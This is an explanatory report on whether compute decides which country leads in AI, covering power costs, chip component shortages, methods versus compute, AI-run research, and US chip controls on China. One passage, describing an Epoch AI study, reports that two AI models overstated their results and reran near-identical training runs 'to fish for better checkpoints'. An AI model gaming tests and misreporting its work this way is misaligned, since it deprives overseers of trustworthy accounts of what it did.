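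In the model, electricity takes less than 5% of revenue, so doubling its price does about as little harm as doubled coal prices did to the Irish manufacturers Mokyr studied. The investment firm New Street Research estimates that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs. Energy's share of a data center's costs is therefore closer to a cotton mill's than to a blast furnace's.

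A delay costs more because working chips earn so much. A center of this size takes in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Opening a year late costs far less than a year of that revenue, because the center still earns money later and the operator usually receives the chips, the largest expense, at the end of construction. A company would still do better to pay double for power than to wait a year. A Wall Street analyst told the researchers, "Power rules everything right now", and they also heard that anyone with electricity ready for chips would find customers whatever the power cost.

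This result depends on a high price for compute. In the model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to a data center's value, which is more than the 3.5% advantage that the best location, the United Arab Emirates, has over the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the cost of power matters more when data centers earn less. If companies built more compute than customers wanted, cheap electricity could take on some of the importance that cheap coal had for ironmasters.

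Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes 22 months to go from approval to the first running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians that leave out early planning, and individual projects vary far more. OpenAI had the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while the American company Colt needed six years after buying land to open a smaller center in Mumbai. An extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place in the model to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The Emirates' first place does not account for the war in Iran, and a long war could push the country down to sixth.

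Most of the waiting is for a grid connection. In 2023 a new American power source took five years on average to connect, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers of gas turbines, has sold its output through 2028. Many operators install their own gas turbines while they wait, much as mill owners near Manchester bought steam engines when the rivers ran low. This can save a year or more, but the power costs more, and few contractors have done it for the largest sites.

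China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Goujon and colleagues forecast that by 2030 it will be able to supply 280 gigawatts of data centers at or below $80 per megawatt-hour. Much of this power would come from coal plants, most of which now run less than half the time. Chinese AI hardware uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so the 280 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of data centers using Nvidia hardware, still enough to match the projected American total.

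China does not have enough chips to fill such data centers. Horinger uses 170 megawatts for its 81,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei will make AI chips equal to about 880,000 H100s in 2026, which at that ratio would need roughly 1.8 gigawatts, or less than 1% of the forecast supply. China has far more electricity than the United States but only about a seventh of its AI compute, so electricity has not been decisive. Export controls on chips complicate the test, because nobody knows how much compute China would have built with free access to Nvidia's products. Electricity still affects where companies place their chips, as coal affected where nineteenth-century industry settled, because a company can ship chips to a site with available power sooner than it can bring new power to the chips.

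### A shortage that moves

An AI chip needs logic (the silicon that does the arithmetic), memory, and packaging (the step that joins the two) in nearly fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution between them is therefore close to zero, and the scarcest one limits output. If the industry has enough logic for 10 million chips, packaging for 8 million and memory for 6 million, it can make 6 million chips. A third more memory would raise output to 8 million, but memory beyond that would add nothing until packaging capacity grew. Electricity supply also limits how many of the finished chips companies can run.

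Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the bottleneck in AI chip production has moved. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, when the four largest American chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC expanded that capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck in 2025. HBM rose from about half of the cost of a chip's components at the start of 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025, and the shortage will probably last through 2027. Fabrication could be the next bottleneck. In 2024 and 2025 the four designers used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs on which foundries make chips), so they could outbid phone makers for more, but that will get harder as their share grows.

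Makers of the scarce component earn large profits while the shortage lasts. SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*). Customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines. The shortage has spread to DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, because manufacturers moved capacity to HBM and cloud companies ordered more of both. World DRAM revenue, which includes HBM, rose 24.5% in one quarter to more than $192 billion (Evertiq, 2026, *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering*). SK hynix accounted for $55.3 billion of this (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). If Bernstein's estimate is right, only about a seventh of SK hynix's DRAM revenue came from HBM.

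High prices, which result from a shortage caused largely by American data centers, have also helped the Chinese memory maker CXMT, which is trying to produce a Chinese substitute for foreign HBM. Its share of the world's DRAM capacity has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024, and Goujon and colleagues expect the extra revenue to support its expansion.

South Korea has made money from the shortage but does not lead in AI. Its companies make more than four-fifths of the world's HBM, yet in June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI cluster operating there. Taiwan and the Netherlands also control stages of chip production that nobody can do without, and neither leads in AI. These stages are necessary and can be denied to others, but controlling them has not been decisive.

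Analysts disagree about what limits AI now. Goujon and colleagues name energy as the main limit on data centers outside China, while Epoch AI names memory. Both can be right, because memory limits how many chips the world can make and power affects who can switch them on first. In the United States, a new chip adds little AI compute until a site has power for it. Building another power plant in China would add almost none.

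The shifting bottleneck undermines the idea that a single country can control compute. A British ironmaster could get coal, ore and skilled workers in the same county, but no country holds every stage of compute production. The shifts leave open whether the country with the most compute leads. Someone who thinks compute is decisive could argue that they don't matter to whoever owns the finished chips, since those chips already contain every component.

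How long a shortage lasts also matters to anyone who wants to exploit it. The packaging shortage eased within about a year. The memory shortage may last three years, a grid connection can take five, and a new rare earth mine takes eight. A supplier that wants to keep a rival behind for a decade would need to control several stages one after another, or one that is unusually hard to copy, such as lithography.

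Even if Huawei's memory shortage eases, its chips' lower computing power per gigabyte of memory could keep it far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and, as Chinese production grows, 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 ratios gives a gap of about 100, so if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory, it would produce around 1% as much compute as Nvidia that year.

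## Studies of what drives AI progress: compute, ideas and researchers

If compute alone drove AI progress, a hundredfold gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's would settle which country leads. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* comes close to this view, calling the growth of compute the key to AI progress, though it also counts algorithms and data as important. The history is also consistent with other explanations, because compute, methods and the number of researchers have all grown fast at the same companies in the same years. Isolating the effect of any one of them requires holding the others constant.

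### How much compute a fixed score takes

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by picking a level of performance and finding out how much compute developers needed to reach it each year. If a 2026 model matches a 2025 model with a third of the training compute, methods have become three times as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

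Published estimates range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The sixfold figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the others. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The last column shows the share of yearly progress that methods would explain if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of its range since 2010.

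| What the estimate covers | Published | Yearly fall in compute needed | Share of progress due to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 2025 | 1.5-fold | 21% |
| Pretraining, models near the frontier | 2025 | 2.5-fold | 38% |
| Pretraining | 2024 | 3-fold | 42% |
| All stages of development | 2025 | 3.5-fold | 45% |
| Benchmark scores | 2025 | 6-fold | 54% |
| All stages of development | 2026 | 10-fold | 60% |

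The gains from compute and methods multiply, so their shares are calculated from doublings. A 4.5-fold increase from compute is 2.2 doublings and a threefold increase from methods is 1.6, so compute accounts for 58% of the total and methods for 42%. In most of these estimates, the two contribute roughly equally.

Methods may still explain less of any one company's lead than of overall progress, because they spread through papers, released models and people who change jobs, while a company's data center does nothing for its rivals. Jevons made the same point about improved engines. DeepSeek, for instance, matched GPT-4 at a tenth of the training cost less than two years after GPT-4 came out. Over that time, efficiency gains of 3- to 3.5-fold a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 to 9, so DeepSeek was close to the trend.

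Matching an existing model may be easier than these averages suggest. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, argues that the cost of doing so falls about 60-fold a year. A commenter thought 16- to 26-fold was reasonable for benchmark scores, but that even this overestimated the progress in methods.

### What a given score costs to use

The newest figures are for the cost of using AI rather than building it. For Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games at different dates. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents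 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after the score first becomes possible, by 75-fold a year at first and by 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors match its performance. If so, the fast early fall in price implies that the premium does not last long.

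Other studies have found slower or less regular price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold decline a year. Epoch AI's earlier *LLM inference price trends* found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen.

Better methods explain only part of the fall in the price of an answer, because that price also depends on the price of chips and the seller's profit margin. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the cost of a given score has fallen six times as fast as the cost of compute. If that is a ratio of growth rates, cheaper hardware accounts for about a sixth of the decline. A reader, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so some of the fall may be a subsidy.

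### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Analysts measure progress in methods indirectly, by estimating how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and attributing the rest of the improvement to methods. Economists measure productivity the same way, and both measures have the same weakness, since the remainder includes every influence the analyst left out. In AI, one of these is better training data. The researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what is called algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

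The calculation also assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale. The table's figures for small and large models show that it does not. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

capability = min(methods, compute) × compute

Suppose a lab's capability equals its compute multiplied by the smaller of its compute and its methods. With 10 units of each, capability is 100. If its researchers raise methods to 100 while compute stays at 10, capability is still 100. If compute then rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000. An analyst who saw only the last step would credit compute with the whole gain, although the same compute without the new methods would have raised capability to only 1,000. Real methods are less extreme, but some help only in very large training runs, and a lab without the compute for such runs gets little from knowing them.

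The most important point for the comparison with coal is that researchers find new methods by running experiments, which use compute. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for the final training of released models, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not end up in a product. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change the division of credit. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Suppose they are also a third of research spending and compute is the other two-thirds. If companies spend their money well, each input's share of spending approximates its effect on research. Staff and chips have both grown about threefold a year, so compute would account for two-thirds of the progress in methods. Since methods make up 42% of total progress,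 this would add 28 points to compute's direct 58%, for a total of 86%.

The assumptions are generous, and as with any cost share, the arithmetic holds only for small changes, so it doesn't apply to a lab that lost most of its compute and kept all its researchers.

### Whether researchers can make up for missing compute

Whether skilled researchers can make up for having less compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. They might need less compute because they choose experiments well or try ideas on small models first. But they eventually have to test an idea at full size, and thinking can't replace that test.

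Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behavior of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, they must have found the two easy to swap. The equation is

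ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured research compute by how many experiments near the size of the company's largest model it could run, instead of by arithmetic operations. If a company's research compute and the compute for its main training run both grow tenfold, its researchers have ten times as much compute by the first measure but can run no more full-size experiments than before. Because models grew so quickly, the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as a buyer would if it had no good substitute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero and means that researchers and full-size experiments are almost perfect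 complements.

In a production function with two equally weighted inputs, a lab whose compute falls to a tenth keeps 46% of its research output if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, and 10% if σ is close to zero. A country with many good researchers could therefore compensate for a chip embargo fairly well under the first estimate but not under the second.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, and the most important variable, research compute, is the most crudely measured. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's later figure for OpenAI implies a ratio of nine to one,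 27 times as high, though the definitions may differ. Even an error that large would not affect the estimates if it were the same every year, but if the ratio changed over time, both are off.

Later work has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies randomly vary how much staff and compute each team gets or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but deliberately leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back humans and AI alike.

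### Where researchers work and what they cost

Unlike chips under export control, researchers can legally move between countries. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China, up from 11% in China three years earlier. The American lead in AI therefore depends partly on people trained at Chinese universities, and a growing number of such people now have good jobs in China.

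The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 of them still there in 2025.

Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Pay is harder to establish because companies publish little about it. Whitfill and Wu had financial accounts from DeepMind up to 2023 and from OpenAI only up to 2018. For the rest, they estimated wages from job advertisements, visa records and pay websites, assuming that salary is 40% of a researcher's total pay. The public figures from 2025 are mostly about a few top employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta replied that such sums were for very few senior people.

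Even that sum is small next to spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending grows about fourfold a year. At that level of spending, a researcher who made the company's compute 1% more productive would be worth about $100 million a quarter. If talent and compute are complements, one would expect high pay for a few people, because a good decision is worth more when it directs more chips. High pay also fits the revenue figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In May 2026, revenue per employee was roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any large public technology company.

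English mechanics in the 1790s were scarce for a similar reason, and Parliament tried to keep them in the country by law. AI researchers also resemble them in that part of what they know comes from practice with equipment that few places have. A university can teach the mathematics, but it is much harder to learn what goes wrong in a large training run without having worked with thousands of chips.

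### When compute does the research

Compute can run AI systems that propose experiments, write the code and interpret the results, so it may replace some of the researchers AI development used to need. Coal never replaced mechanics in this way, since people had to design every new engine.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of research skill, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. They wrote eight problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test described experiments in words, and a second AI system, the same one throughout, wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford to attempt the problems with the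 same coding system and limits. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

The score measures how much compute a model saves. If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2, the same gain as using a chip twice as fast. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The multiplier for the best models of their time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

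The quality of the final result, measured relative to the expert's, grew more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period with no acceleration. Recent models have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, but the quality of their answers has not improved nearly as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check, which suits AI. They also did not count the compute a model uses to think, so when a model reasons at length before each experiment, part of the saving in chip time is compute moved from experiments to reasoning. When they put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgment alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive, and it does project a trend less than a year old several years ahead.

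In a harder test for Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether models could invent a training method as good as SDPO, which people had recently published and the models had never seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's best method, which drew on older techniques, achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and after adjusting for that, Owen and Bye credited it with 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

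Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training scored higher, but knowing the idea was not enough to match the paper's results.

SDPO is only one published method, and it sets a high bar because it was published for having worked. Most human projects produce nothing as good, so a fair test would also count the failures. The two studies are compatible, because a model can be very good at choosing the next step toward a measurable goal and still seldom have an idea that changes how people approach the problem.

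Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People found the deep improvements, such as Muon, a new training procedure that cut the time by 21%, while AI has mostly found shallower ones. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested how often models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two safety research proposals was better. The best model agreed 60% of the time, and other people agreed an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026), by Zhong, Xu and colleagues, compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

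Companies are nevertheless spending compute on AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share began at 1% or less.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this effect would have to be for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where a 2.7-fold gain in the efficiency of methods adds about 6.5 points. Historically, methods have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. For each gain in methods to generate enough extra research to produce the next gain at least as quickly, each point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

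They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive after the index rose 16 points, and 9% compounded 16 times is about four. The true figure is probably lower, because they think the staff exaggerated, but they also expect it to rise. Below the threshold, AI speeds up research but the speedup doesn't sustain itself, and companies still need more compute every year to keep up the pace.

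Such a process would change the coal comparison more than anything in the price data. The Dutch could import coal but not metalworkers' experience, whereas a country with many chips but few researchers might soon rent or download part of the skill it lacks and run as many copies as its chips allowed. Based on Owen and Bye's evidence, it could not yet get all of that skill this way.

Compute would stay scarce even if AI systems could do research cheaply. If experiments and research labor are complements, a lab with unlimited AI researchers would have more experiments than its chips could run, so each extra chip would be worth more than before. If they are substitutes, a lab could use spare chips to run more AI researchers. In both cases, having more compute becomes a bigger advantage and having more people a smaller one.

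## A live test: US chip controls on China

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep its advantage in compute by denying China the most advanced AI chips. This is the closest any government has come to testing the effect of denying a rival compute. But American officials kept changing the terms, Chinese companies rented chips abroad that they could not buy at home, and by 2026 the Chinese government was rejecting some of the chips that Washington would have allowed.

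### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, issues the rules, and their stated aim has widened. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the first rule, of October 7, 2022, as a restriction on exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance. The rule of November 2026 is meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models with American chips, because such models could support military and intelligence work. Whether the controls have succeeded depends partly on which aim they are judged by. Chinese companies could match American models on public tests while China's armed forces still ran short of chips, and the tests would not reveal the shortage.

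| Date | What changed | What Chinese companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for the fastest AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Buy chips that Nvidia redesigned to stay under the limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits; licenses for Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world | Buy weaker chips, or rent strong ones from foreign owners |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with licenses worldwide; never enforced | Rent abroad as before |
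| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Buy H200s if both governments agreed |
| May 2026 | A reminder that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied | Rent from foreign owners |
| November 2026 | Licenses for overseas data centers that serve Chinese clients | Rent small amounts, or buy Chinese chips |

The first rule restricted chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. A year later BIS dropped the test for link speed, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also began to require licenses for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they meant to use the chips. But Chinese companies could still rent time on chips that foreign firms owned. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026)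 gives the example of Megaspeed, which built data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers and required licenses almost everywhere, including for data centers of this kind. After protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

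In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls by ending the presumption that officials would refuse licenses for the H200 and similar chips. Exporters must certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment. Sales of each chip to China may not exceed half the number American customers have received, so the allowance for the H200 will hardly grow once American buyers move on to newer chips. BIS still presumed that it would refuse licenses for Chinese companies' foreign sites, so a company could hope to install H200s in Shanghai but not in its own data center in Malaysia.

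Some exporters thought the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had lapsed along with the Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified on May 31 that it had not.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, controls who uses the chips as well as who buys them. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides significant compute to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 of them, less than 1% of Huawei's data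 center at Horinger. Data centers that already serve Chinese clients above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shopper or a social media user sees next. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have TSMC make their chips.

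BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce stood in the way of action on chip exports. Any failures of the controls before November 2026 may therefore be due more to reluctant enforcement than to the limits of denying China chips.

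### What Chinese companies are short of

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centers supplied roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies before the November rule (Kok, Yew and Ng 2026, *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*). The rule's effects came quickly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that less access to advanced compute could lengthen the development of a future version of its Hunyuan model, adding, "It sets everyone back in China". A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centers. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that was to serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

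Nobody yet knows how many licenses BIS will grant, so less than the full 30% may disappear. If all of it did, the loss in research output would depend on how well researchers can replace the missing compute. In the production function with equally weighted inputs, a 30% cut in compute lowers research output by about 16% at the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of the elasticity, and by 30% if researchers cannot replace compute at all.

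The lost growth is a bigger problem. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the overseas compute available to Chinese companies would rise from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. That increase of 1.8 million is about twice what Huawei will make in 2026.

Chinese factories can't fill the gap soon. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, according to Benjamin Ho of Maybank, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, according to Wang's figures. Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centers at home. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from those rivals. Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model.

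Some restricted chips reach China anyway. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the quantity is large. Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it ships them, and China reports many times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Some of these are ordinary servers, which companies may sell freely, but the average price per server is high, so Nanos and colleagues argue that many contain AI chips. That inference is reasonable, though customs data cannot show what was in a particular shipment. If they are right, China has more than the 10% of the world's compute that Epoch AI found, and the controls have been weaker than their text suggests.

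### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese models are between two and eight months behind American ones, depending on who measures and how. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model's release date with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release.

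The lag is shortest at release and grows by a day every day until a better model appears. By December 3 it had reached 93 days. But counting from the release of the weights makes Moonshot look slower than it was. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already fourth on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on October 26, three points behind the best American model, according to 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*. Measured to that date, the lag was 55 days. Raschka also warns that companies may reach a score with private models before they release anything, which could hide part of the American lead.

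Data covering longer periods and government tests show larger gaps. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and that every frontier model in that time was American. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best models released four months before it.

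| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and leading models in 2025 tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks, 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months |
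| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, November 2026 | 2 months |

The table suggests that the gap has shrunk, but its rows measure different things. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers may train models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth.

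The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with headline scores that seemed to put it level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, argued that a closer look at the benchmarks did not support this. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that a British and American study then gave Kimi K3 32.2% on tests of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Three months later, a DeepSeek model ranked second on Artificial Analysis's hacking test. The tests differ, so the two results don't show how fast Chinese companies are catching up, but they make it hard to claim that those companies are stuck in this field.

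Gaps in points or percentages are hard to interpret by themselves, because even a few points can take months to gain. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 has been 8 points, equivalent to four months.

Chinese models look better on price. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model in September was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Anyone with chips can offer an open-weight model, so competition should push its price toward the cost of running it. The owner of a closed model can charge more, so part of the price difference is profit margin rather than efficiency.

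Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also compares the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months on this measure, but their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates lasted, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, the rates are based on few models, and a follower that has caught up can no longer copy the leader, so there is little reason to expect the faster rate to last that long.

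None of these measures counts how many people a company can serve, which is where a chip shortage should hurt most. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A Chinese company can still spread its model by releasing the weights, since customers then supply their own chips, but it gives up much of the revenue.

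### The case that the controls work slowly

Supporters of the controls can explain the narrow gap in 2026 without conceding that the controls failed. Chips run for years, so Chinese companies trained their recent models on H800s and other chips that they had bought legally before new rules banned them, as well as on rented and smuggled chips. The 2026 models therefore show what Chinese companies could do when the controls were still easy to avoid.

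The size of the gap also roughly fits the difference in compute. 10% of the world's AI compute is in China. If that is 70% of what Chinese companies use, and the rest is abroad, they have about 14% of the total, or a fifth of the American 72%. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and better methods add a factor of about 3, for a combined gain of about 13.5-fold. At that rate, a company with the same methods and a fifth of the compute would reach each score about seven and a half months later. Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months.

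The close match is partly luck, because national totals include chips that serve customers and are a poor guide to the largest cluster any one company can use. The arithmetic still gives a sense of scale. If Chinese companies lost all the computing power they rent abroad, the lag would grow by less than two months. If they had to rely entirely on Huawei chips with Chinese memory, which could come to 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, the lag would approach 21 months once their older chips no longer mattered. By this estimate, the controls have hardly begun to take effect.

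Chinese companies can shorten the lag without more compute by employing very good researchers and by distilling American models, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI considers being "compute-poor" a huge handicap, but treats both as possible ways to make up for it. Distillation helps a follower more than a leader, because someone else has to build the stronger model first. This would explain why Chinese models can come so close to American ones without having led Epoch AI's index at any time since 2023.

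### The case that they speed up Chinese chipmaking

Chinese chipmakers used to lack customers. Nvidia's chips were better and its software was familiar, so an engineer who chose Huawei took a risk for no obvious gain. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Companies get better at making chips largely by making them, so critics argue that every order SMIC wins because of the controls makes it a stronger competitor later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for looser controls, arguing that competition from American companies abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals.

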